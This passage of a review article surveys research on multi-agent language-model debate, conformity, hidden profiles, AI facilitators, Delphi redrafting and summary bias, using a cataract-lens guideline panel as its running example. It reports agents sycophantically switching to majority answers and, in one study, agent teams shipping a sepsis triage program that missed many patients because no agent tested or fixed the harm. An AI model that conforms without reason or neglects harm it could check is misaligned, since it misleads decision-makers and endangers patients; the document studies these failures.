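| 1 | 8% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 35% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 4 | 26% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 5 | 8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |

In this example, a vote after the round is slightly less accurate than a vote before it. With five independent agents, each with a belief of 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, it is right 66.7% of the time on average, because all five agents have updated on the same answers and an unlucky first round misleads them together. But the chance that all five agree rises from 8.8% to 12.3%.

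The result rests on the strong assumptions that the agents are identical, that each one sees all the answers, and that every answer counts as one unit of evidence however good its reasoning. More precisely, the proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Choi and colleagues show that this condition can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbors, although beliefs stayed roughly constant in their test of a sparse layout. For agents that differ, they prove a weaker result about the group's pooled belief. This result requires all agents to read one another and to start with the same total count.

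Their data fit the theory better on some tasks than on others. Over five rounds, the Qwen agents' average accuracy stayed at 80% in medicine but fell from 49% to 40% in formal logic. The published series appears to start after the first exchange, since single Qwen agents were right on 81% of the arithmetic questions but the series for that task starts at 54%. If so, the first exchange lowered accuracy on arithmetic considerably, and "no change on average" describes only the later rounds.

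### When debate could help

The easiest assumption to doubt is that a right answer persuades no better than a wrong one. A correct diagnosis may explain every symptom while a wrong one leaves some unexplained, and an agent that reads both could notice the difference. Hu, Tan and colleagues build their theory on this possibility in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (2025). They assume that a hidden concept, such as the true explanation of the problem, determines how likely each response is. If at least one agent's first response fits the true concept better than any false concept, debate is expected to make the agents more accurate than they would be without such a response. Under further conditions, debate also beats a vote on the first answers.

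In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much one right answer helps. They used questions with known answers and varied how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helped, as Hu and colleagues' theory predicts, but the agent was still usually wrong. The number of peers supporting the right answer evidently mattered a great deal, which is closer to Choi's account.

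Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations, and that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, a lead agent first answers alone, and the program checks how much probability the model gave to each fragment of its final answer. If the model was confident, the program stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer, and the lead agent can then consult others one at a time.

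On 500 math problems, this system running on Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for a three-agent debate. It generated about a fifth as much text as the vote and less than a tenth as much as the debate. With GPT-4.1 mini, all the methods scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, so the system's main advantage over voting is that it generates less text. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to when an agent needs help, since answers that scored at least 0.99 on the confidence measure were wrong 14.5% of the time. If the lead agent is sure of a mistaken belief about how a lens works, no other agent will get to challenge it.

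Another option is to train agents to recognize good arguments. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model produce several solutions to a math problem, show it two of them, which often conflict, and reward it if its next answer is right. They also add a term to Choi's model for the agent's own critique of the arguments. In the earlier example, suppose this critique adds one unit to the agent's counts. If the whole unit goes to the right answer, the expected counts are (7, 4) instead of (6, 4), and the belief in that answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64. If the unit is split 60:40, like the existing belief, the belief stays at 0.60.

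The gains shrink in later rounds. A second critique of the same quality raises the expected belief from 0.64 to only about 0.66, because it adds one unit to a larger total. The agents also read increasingly similar text, so their errors become more correlated and the effective panel size falls. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why debates often improve in the first rounds and then get worse. They report that their training improved debate on math tests for three small models. But the training needs problems whose answers a program can check, so it can't directly teach agents to weigh seeing halos against needing reading glasses.

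### Conformity and second thoughts

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a view that someone has stated. Researchers usually call it conformity when the view is a group's. An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers may not be conforming, because models also change their answers when asked the same question again.

Hao and colleagues separated these effects using five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents had first disagreed. Each agent answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. When the agents reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept when alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when the agent saw the others' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one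 wrong answer with another.

Seeing the reasoning changed another 487 answers that had not changed in either of the other conditions. Of these, 146 changed from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so the persuasive arguments were no more often good than bad. Across 4,900 questions, including those on which the agents had agreed from the start, the majority vote was right 76.2% of the time before the second round. This rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they held a full debate, which used 57% more text. Parente's forecasting experiment with people had similar results. The share of answers that changed varied widely between models, however. Reconsidering alone changed 12% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74% of Qwen3-Plus's.

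Using different models doesn't prevent rapid convergence. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. Shu then checked their verdicts by running the programs. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate. Accuracy changed by less than one point, and 96.3% of the changed verdicts followed the majority the model had seen.

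Shu then repeated the second round with less information, on a similar set of 280 programs. Asking the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict produced 80% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons produced 92%, and unanimity was only 4.3 percentage points higher after a full debate. Random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69%, and about nine in ten of the changed verdicts followed the random majority. Most of the convergence therefore occurred even without seeing other judges' verdicts, but the judges also tended to follow the majority when the verdicts they saw were random.

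The 291 programs were easier than average. Shu started with 600 and dropped every program on which any judge failed to give a readable verdict in any round. The judges had initially split 4–3 on 28.5% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.4% of those kept. They may behave differently on harder cases. One judge gave most of the unreadable replies, but unanimity rose just as sharply when Shu removed that judge from the panel.

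A strong argument doesn't always help agents resist a wrong majority. In logic-puzzle experiments reported in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents facing a wrong majority did worse, though how much worse varied by model. Teammates of GPT-5 mini corrected their errors less often than teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1 mini (80% versus 93% in the larger puzzles), even though GPT-5 mini's reasoning was better. One explanation is that weaker models cannot tell how good an argument is.

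Some results are more favorable to debate. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models exchanged feedback once and a third model judged the outcome. The final answers were more accurate than a single model's in 20 of 21 settings, and more accurate than those from a model reconsidering its answer alone, also in 20. But the debaters' own answers after the exchange were more accurate than those from reconsidering alone in only 9 settings. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from combining two different models through a judge. The study did not compare debate with a vote among independent answers.

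### A replay of 100 human groups

Unlike these experiments, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares agents with people in the same situation, using recorded online discussions of a logic puzzle. Players see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". The right answer is to turn over the vowels and the odd numbers, since only those cards can break the rule. Most people working alone get it wrong.

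For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a matching group of agents and gave each agent one participant's answer from before the discussion. Agents that started from their own answers would show little about how people deliberate, because a current model can usually solve the puzzle. All the agents in the main test ran on one DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before replying.

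The rate of full agreement among the human groups depends on how silent participants are counted. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the records kept their last selection as their final answer. Counted that way, only 24% of the human groups reached full agreement, but the figure was 57% when Shao counted only participants who had posted. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51.1% reached full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but a separate one based on the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps.

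Agreement was a poor guide to whether the agents were right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers in a famous puzzle with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the model wouldn't recognize it, but kept the logic the same. The reasoning agents agreed as often as before, but now mostly on a wrong answer.

| Groups | Puzzle | All agreed, right answer | All agreed, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
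| Human, silent members included | Original | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Chat agents | Original | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning agents | Original | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Chat agents | Reworded | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Reasoning agents | Reworded | 24.7% | 74.0% |
| Chat agents, messages hidden | Original | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Reasoning agents, messages hidden | Original | 91.0% | 0% |

Agents in the chat and reasoning modes seem to agree for different reasons. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other on the original puzzle, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement depended on the messages. Reasoning agents agreed 91% of the time without seeing any messages, always on the right answer. When they could read each other's messages, agreement rose to 100%, but 11.7% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not hide the messages on the reworded puzzle, so it is unclear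 whether the reasoning agents persuaded each other of the wrong answer there or each reached it alone.

The agents kept to their roles poorly, which may explain part of the gap between them and people. Only 17% of the reasoning agents and 35% of the chat agents ended with the answer they started with. Telling agents to stay in role reduced full agreement in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, but also reminding them of their starting answer on every turn did not reduce it further. The agents also almost never stayed silent. Groups using a second model, Qwen3-14B, reached full agreement less often (65.7%), so the size of the gap depends on the model as well as the procedure.

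### Questions without a right answer

Shao also used agents to replay a classroom discussion in Japan about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents converged *less* than the students and held more firmly to their assigned opinions. With only five groups and 20 students, this is weak evidence at best, but other research on opinion questions also finds that agents rarely change their positions.

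Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys. On each turn, a prompt told the agent to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position. Agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the committee, and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet agents finished with the same answer option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Stated agreement therefore mostly reflects the tone of the instructions, which makes it a poor measure of consensus.

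Although the final answers stayed fixed, one model's support for its own position weakened after a peer disagreed. Qian measured how strongly Qwen3.8-27B endorsed the text of its earlier position, and the model's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Neither a count of final answers nor a guideline that recorded only which option each agent chose would show this change.

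An agent can reasonably keep its answer if it has taken the other arguments into account. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) looks for evidence that agents do this on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, such as climate policy and healthcare. The study covers 1,980 runs with 11 configurations of recent models. Five agents completed the same survey as the human participants, discussed the topic for two rounds, and completed the survey again. In a third of the runs, they skipped the discussion, which shows how much answers change just from repeating the survey.

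The survey asks people to rate a list of considerations and to rank several policies. From the answers, Flechtner calculates the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to measure whether a group shares an understanding of how considerations relate to policies. For each pair of members, let ρ_C be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and ρ_P the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is

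DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs)

Members can score well without agreeing on a policy. If two members' ratings of the considerations and rankings of the policies both correlate at −0.4, they get the maximum score of 1, because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the considerations. If their ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at only 0.3, they score 0, because something other than the listed considerations separates them.

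The agents scored about as well as people on an index of how respectfully they argued and how well they gave reasons (2.94 against 2.98 on a four-point scale). But their score rose by only about 0.03 when the prompt spelled out the norms of good deliberation, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The margin of error for the agents' gain included zero. The agents improved most on a concrete question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on Swiss healthcare reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

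The agents also disagreed less to begin with. On a measure of how far apart members' survey answers were, the agents started at 6.5 and people at 18.8. Groups that combined models from different companies started at about 9.5. During discussion, people moved 1.2 points closer together, while the agents moved 0.3 to 0.4 points apart. Even so, the agents still held a much narrower range of views than the people did after the discussion.

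Flechtner then tried to add the missing variety by using personas built from survey data. For three topics, a program sorted the human participants' ratings into five clusters, and a model described each cluster's values without personal details such as age or occupation. A second model checked each description by trying to infer the original priorities from it. Each five-agent group got all five personas. Across 60 discussions, the starting distance rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve (a change of −0.06, not statistically significant). Agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas people had moved further on the policies.

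Flechtner interprets this as agents adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions. The instructions suggest a simpler explanation. They required each agent to adopt its viewpoint consistently in both the survey and the discussion, and each persona had to describe which policies it would support or oppose, so an agent that kept its policy ranking was following its prompt. The clusters were also very uneven. On one topic they contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, so three of the five seats went to views that only 5 of 29 participants held. Giving each cluster one seat is a reasonable way to cover the range of views, but it makes the group more divided than the assembly it came from, so the agents faced a harder test than the people did.

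Social pressure appears to affect people more on questions of value than on questions of fact. These studies suggest the opposite for models, which readily switched to the majority's answer on code and exam questions but seldom changed their answers on questions of opinion. The studies used different models, prompts and measures, so nobody has yet tested the contrast directly.

### What agreement between agents can tell a reader

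On a factual question, agreement is most informative before the agents have read each other's answers. In Shu's full set of 600 programs, the judges' first majority was right 65.3% of the time when they split 4–3 and 85.5% of the time otherwise, so a close vote was a sign of a possible mistake. After three rounds of debate on the smaller set, that sign was gone, because 99.3% of verdicts were unanimous, including every wrong one. A designer can preserve it by saving the first answers and, before any exchange, checking the contested ones against an outside source, such as a trial's published figures.

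If a debate overturns the initial majority answer, someone should read the argument that changed it. When Hao and colleagues compared full debate with private reconsideration, debate turned 107 wrong majority answers into right ones and 107 right ones into wrong ones, so a changed answer was not in itself a sign of improvement. A model that reads the debate may not judge it reliably either. Shu describes one such model in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that could overrule the majority, but only 43% of its reversals in the experiments were correct.

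Even unanimous first answers are weak evidence that people would agree on a question of value, because the agents may never have held different views. Suppose all six agents on a cataract panel recommend considering multifocal lenses. The designer can ask the same model the same question several times without personas or discussion. If it gives the same recommendation, the agreement may reflect the model's usual answer rather than a compromise between a patient, a surgeon and a commissioner. If it gives a different one, the personas or the rounds had some effect, and comparing the agents' first and last positions shows which. Neither result shows whether patients would accept the recommendation, but the agents' reasons can still be a useful list of points to raise with them.

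## What a facilitator does, in human and simulated panels

On the AI cataract panel, a single chair agent ran the whole process. Human panels often split this work between a chair, a moderator and support staff. Here, "facilitator" means anyone who does any of this work. Each task can change the recommendation differently.

| Task | Example from a cataract panel | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
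| Frame the question | Ask whether to "offer" or "consider" multifocal lenses | Nobody votes for an option that isn't listed |
| Supply evidence | Circulate the trials on halos and reading glasses | Members mostly discuss what the review covers |
| Give turns | Ask the lay member to speak before the surgeons | The first speakers can set the terms of the discussion |
| Draw out private knowledge | Ask what members know that isn't in the review | A decisive fact may never come up |
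| Summarize | List the points of agreement and difference | Members respond to the summary and miss what it omits |
| Redraft statements | Add "for patients who rarely drive at night" | Agreement can rise because the wording is vaguer |
| Decide when to stop | Close the discussion after two rounds | An early favorite may win before anyone challenges it |

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process interventions, such as keeping time and managing turns, from content interventions, in which the facilitator adds information or recommends an option. The two are hard to separate in practice, because even a facilitator who never gives an opinion chooses how to word the question and which arguments go into the summary.

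Some guideline groups divide the work between drafters, voters and a moderator. *Application of the PANELVIEW instrument to evaluate the guideline development process* (Goossen, Bieler and colleagues, 2024) describes a German guideline on severe injuries for which teams of clinical experts proposed the wording and strength of each recommendation. Delegates from more than 20 medical societies then discussed the proposals and voted on them in a meeting run by a neutral moderator. The delegates could change the text, but they started from the experts' version.

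### Evidence on human chairs and leaders

Murphy and colleagues found ten studies that compared the nominal group technique with informal discussion. The nominal groups made better decisions in five, did equally well in four and did worse in one. They tended to do better in studies that used facilitators, often trained ones, and kept close to the standard format, but the study where they did worse also followed that format. Trained facilitators and the standard format usually appeared together, so we can't tell from these studies how much the facilitator contributed.

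In experiments on leaders' behavior, groups produced more options when the leader encouraged diverse opinions instead of consensus, and when a leader with an opinion held it back instead of opening with it. A chair can do both without extra resources, although a longer list of options doesn't guarantee a better choice.

Few researchers have directly tested whether a facilitator improves decisions. George and colleagues found better decisions in groups that had one. Anson and colleagues found that a facilitator may help a group work together without improving its decisions. Observers of consensus conferences considered a facilitative chair one of the most important factors in their success, but they relied on observation and questionnaires, not an experiment. Murphy and colleagues concluded in 1998 that a good facilitator probably helps, but that there was "no rigorous evidence" for this.

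Panel members' satisfaction ratings can't fill this gap. Members of the German group rated their chair between 6.1 and 6.8 out of 7 for guiding decisions and making sure everyone could speak. But only 36% to 40% of those invited answered each survey, and the chair or co-chair was among them. The questions also covered only the process, not whether the recommendations were right.

Pagliari (2002), in *Impact of group structure and process on multidisciplinary evidence-based guideline development*, observed a panel over several months as it wrote a guideline for primary care. The members were mostly friendly and kept to the task, but their professional role and status markedly affected how much they contributed. Members with higher status also participated more in the consensus conferences described earlier. A facilitator can counter this effect by asking junior and lay members to speak first.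 Seating may also help, since people in one study participated more when they sat in a circle than in rows.

The schedule also affects how a panel decides. In an experiment by Karau and Kelly, groups under heavy time pressure concentrated on finishing, and their initial preferences had more influence on the decision. Groups under moderate pressure paid closer attention to the information. The German delegates discussed more than 300 recommendations in five all-day meetings, over 60 a day, which leaves little time for anyone to change their mind.

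### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and colleagues found in their student-president experiments that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. This tendency harms decisions most in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where each member's facts favor one option but all the facts together favor another.

Suppose three panel members must choose between lenses A and B, and the better lens is the one with more advantages. All three members know both advantages of lens B. Lens A has three advantages, but each member knows only one, and each knows a different one. Each member therefore counts two advantages for B and one for A, and prefers B. If they pooled their facts, A would win three to two. No voting rule can correct this mistake, because the private votes are unanimous.

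Discussion could correct it, but probably won't. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, the chance that someone mentions a fact known to *n* members is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 66% for each advantage of B and 30% for each advantage of A. On average, the group hears 1.3 points for B and 0.9 for A, with less than a 3% chance of hearing all three points for A. In a group of six, the chance rises to 88% for a fact that everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact that only one member knows. Stasser and colleagues did find that shared facts came up more in large groups and when members had more information to handle.

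Members also tend to offer facts that support the option they already prefer, so each has a reason to talk about B. In a meta-analysis cited by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026, *Consilience*), groups discussed many more facts that everyone knew than facts that only one member knew. They were much less likely to find the right answer than groups where everyone had all the facts.

Stasser suggested using notes and flip charts, making sure members know who has which expertise, and using the nominal group technique, which gives every member a turn. Schittekatte found that groups used a private fact more when the experimenter made it more noticeable or gave it to a second member, but widely shared facts still dominated. Giving everyone the same literature review helped the English panels, but it solves the problem only for facts in the review, and the Canadian patient's point about how people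 understand antibiotics was not among them.

### Language models as facilitators of human groups

Alsobay and colleagues tested whether a facilitator could draw out such facts. They asked 281 groups of five people to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. Counting each good fact as one point and each bad fact as minus one, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on each member's own facts, the runner-up scored 3 and the best city only 1 or 2. The researchers randomly assigned groups to have no facilitator, a single message encouraging everyone to share, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o, an older model, as facilitator. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator knew any facts about the cities.

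Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts, out of 30, than groups with no facilitator, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI facilitator addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, and the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator and 39% of the groups with no facilitator. The human facilitators made no significant difference, but they were untrained participants.

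None of this improved the decisions. The best city was the choice of 31% of groups with no facilitator, 30% with a human and 23% with the AI, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 60% of those with no facilitator and 63% of those with the AI would have chosen the best city. Many groups mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but chose another, so getting people to share more was not enough.

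A newer experiment had a better result. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates. The best candidate was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional". Each member saw four public attributes and two private ones per candidate. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or arguing against an emerging consensus. The facilitator sent the highest-scoring intervention if its score was above 70. It did not know the candidates' ratings.

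All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and in 56.5% of groups with one. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Groups revealed more private facts about the right candidate when the facilitator wrote to everyone (2.3 of 6, against 1.7 without a facilitator), but not significantly more when it wrote to members privately. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may have helped people accept facts that went against their first preference. Participants rated the facilitator higher when it wrote to the whole group, and some disliked not knowing what private messages the others had received.

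Part of the gain may come from members agreeing more often. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with facilitation were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group more inclined to agree would therefore score higher than one equally good at spotting the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote.

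The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups and messages that responded to the state of the discussion. Their task was also easier, because members did not all start out favoring the same wrong option and had an explicit rule for comparing candidates. A cataract panel has no such rule for weighing halos against the need for reading glasses, so even if its members shared all their information, they would still have to make that harder judgment.

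### AI-redrafted Delphi statements

When a Delphi panel rejects a statement, the organizers usually read the panelists' comments and rewrite the statement for the next round. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, 2026) compared people with an AI system at this task. Fifty panelists, randomly split into two groups of 25, rated the same 28 statements on RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the panelists agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one group. For the other, the system read the comments, retrieved passages from a fixed library of documents and drafted new wording with citations. Two researchers then checked each draft and approved or changed it.

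| Redrafting | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Failed statements that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 6 of 8 |
| AI-assisted | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 11 of 15 |

The AI-assisted group improved more in total, but only because more of its statements had failed in the first round. Almost the same share of failed statements passed after redrafting under the two methods, 75% and 73%. Both groups had rated identical text in the first round, so the difference in failures came from the panelists and not from the redrafting. Nello ran no statistical tests comparing the groups.

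No group rated the failed statements again with their original wording, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from rewriting. Some statements would probably have passed a second rating unchanged, because panelists had had time to think or because the first score was low by chance. Nello concludes that the system substantially reduces manual work, but the study did not measure the reviewers' time.

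A higher pass rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the redrafting was good. "Surgeons should offer multifocal lenses" might fail while "multifocal lenses may be suitable for some patients" passes easily, although nobody has changed their view and the second version gives a surgeon less guidance. Editing can remove qualifications too. In three of the four minor corrections to the AI's wording, the reviewer deleted a sentence that began with "However". The reviewer may have been right that the sentences were unnecessary, but a reader of the final statement wouldn't know that they had existed.

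### Agents that hold different facts

Model agents have the same trouble with hidden profiles as people. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All four know that mud blocks the walking trails to North Hill, which makes West City and East Town look better. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge and the tunnel only by combining these facts, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

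Across 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people, who were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts. The models are now old, but newer ones may still have this problem, because better individual reasoning did not reliably make groups better at pooling facts.

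Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first reveals all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly because they didn't share them. A summarizing agent helped less because it could repeat only what others had already revealed. In the structured exchange, each agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. When agents have only one private fact each, as in the evacuation task, this exchange is close to full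 disclosure. It may work less well for agents with long documents.

Telling some agents to dissent was less dependable. In a separate test, one dissenter among four agents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A designer who wants a dissenter therefore needs to test it with the model the panel will use.

For a simulated panel, the simplest remedy is to collect each agent's first judgment and then give every agent all the material. This is much easier with agents than with people, who may not have written down what they know. If the patient agent has read interviews that the others haven't, the facilitator should share the interviews themselves rather than rely on that agent to mention the right passage.

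*Consilience* describes a facilitator program that chooses its next move based on the state of the discussion. After each message, agents report how probable they think each answer is. The program tracks their uncertainty and disagreement, how much the last message repeated or added, the length of the discussion, and signs of premature consensus. It then has an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or, if the agent has said little, share evidence. It assigns the first two tasks to the agent that disagrees most with the group and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

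The premature-consensus score, for example, is *p*(1 − *G*), where *p* is the average probability of the leading answer and *G* is the evidence gain from the last message. It applies early in a discussion if *p* is above 0.70 and *G* is below 0.30. If the agents give "consider" an average probability of 0.80 after a message with a gain of 0.1, the score is 0.72, which is a reason to challenge the answer before taking a vote.

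Babu and colleagues report that this method beat fixed turn-taking on hidden-profile tasks with 12 models, and sometimes beat giving every agent all the facts. It also has a statistical guarantee. The program tries each possible move in a trial copy of the discussion and measures how far the proposed move falls short of the best one. In each round, the shortfall stays below a preset threshold with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%. But the guarantee covers only the next message, judged by the program's own score for the discussion, so the final answer can still be wrong.

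### When no agent checks the whole

A coordinator that divides up the work can create a different problem, in which every agent does its own part and none checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

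No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and the teams put less weight on saving lives. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's result on one task did not predict its result on another.

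Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, or leaving a problem to someone else. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, or tried to fix it. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, helped more. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the project manager wrote before dividing the work.

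After adjusting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the average gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4. That supports the explanation but may overstate it. The model that searched the transcripts for these behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The link was also much weaker on the news task.

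A guideline panel could adapt the idea by making one agent responsible for checking the whole recommendation against the evidence. This is more than routing messages through a central agent, which did worse than a simple vote in Choi and colleagues' experiments. But a safety lead also changes the balance between competing goals. On the sepsis task, the researchers took the single agent's choice as their target. On a cataract panel, an agent with special authority over safety might give halos more weight than patients do, and the recommendation would reflect the agent's assigned role. The agent could instead check that the panel has considered every important harm and benefit, without deciding how much each one counts.

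### One summary, many readers

When every member reads the same summary, its wording, order and omissions affect all of them at once. Suppose the patient agent on a cataract panel warns about night driving and the chair's summary leaves it out. The surgeon and the commissioner never see the warning, so neither mentions it in the next round. The chair then has even less reason to include it in the next summary, and the panel's growing agreement seems to confirm that the point didn't matter. The result is an aggregation artifact, because a different summary of the same first judgments could have led to a different recommendation.

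Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found this kind of omission when five models summarized European Parliament debates. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and left-of-center parties more accurately than others. Instructing the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help. Summarizing each speech separately, under fixed headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combining the summaries reduced the effect of speaking order, but differences by party and language remained.

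*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on collections of short written opinions and found that the order of the opinions had no meaningful effect. Parliamentary speeches are longer, and a debate summary has to keep track of who said what, which may explain why order mattered there. But the models represented minority views less well. On a question about tariffs, people who thought that most Americans disagreed with them got representation scores up to 0.08 lower than others, on a scale from 0 to 1. For randomly chosen groups, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002. The scores came from a model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48), so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size.

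Having the model first count how often each opinion appears can improve coverage of minority views, but *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this works less consistently in smaller models, which may count poorly.

A designer can test whether a summary has changed a panel's answer by saving the first judgments and rerunning only the later steps. One set of reruns uses the original summarizer, another uses a different model, and a third gives the agents each other's full texts instead of a summary. Each version needs many runs because answers vary by chance. If the panel recommends "consider" in 18 of 20 runs with one summarizer and 9 of 20 with another, the recommendation depends heavily on the summarizer. The designer can test the effect of order the same way, by rotating the views so that each one appears first, in the middle and last.

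A quicker check is a test run in which the designer adds a distinctive fact, such as a made-up trial result, to one agent's judgment and sees whether it reaches the other agents. The designer should repeat this with different agents, because a summarizer may pass on the surgeon agent's facts but drop the patient agent's.

Human panels can't rerun a meeting, but members can check that a summary states their position correctly before anyone rates again. Organizers of a large Delphi panel can also randomly assign half the members to rate the original statement and half to rate the redrafted one. If agreement rises equally in both halves, the new wording probably didn't cause the increase.

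## Rules for turning individual judgments into one result

After the final round, someone has to combine the panel members' judgments into one result. Suppose ten members rate multifocal lenses for one kind of patient on the 1–9 scale, giving ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5, although no member chose a rating close to 5. The median is 5 because it is halfway between the fifth rating (2) and the sixth (8).

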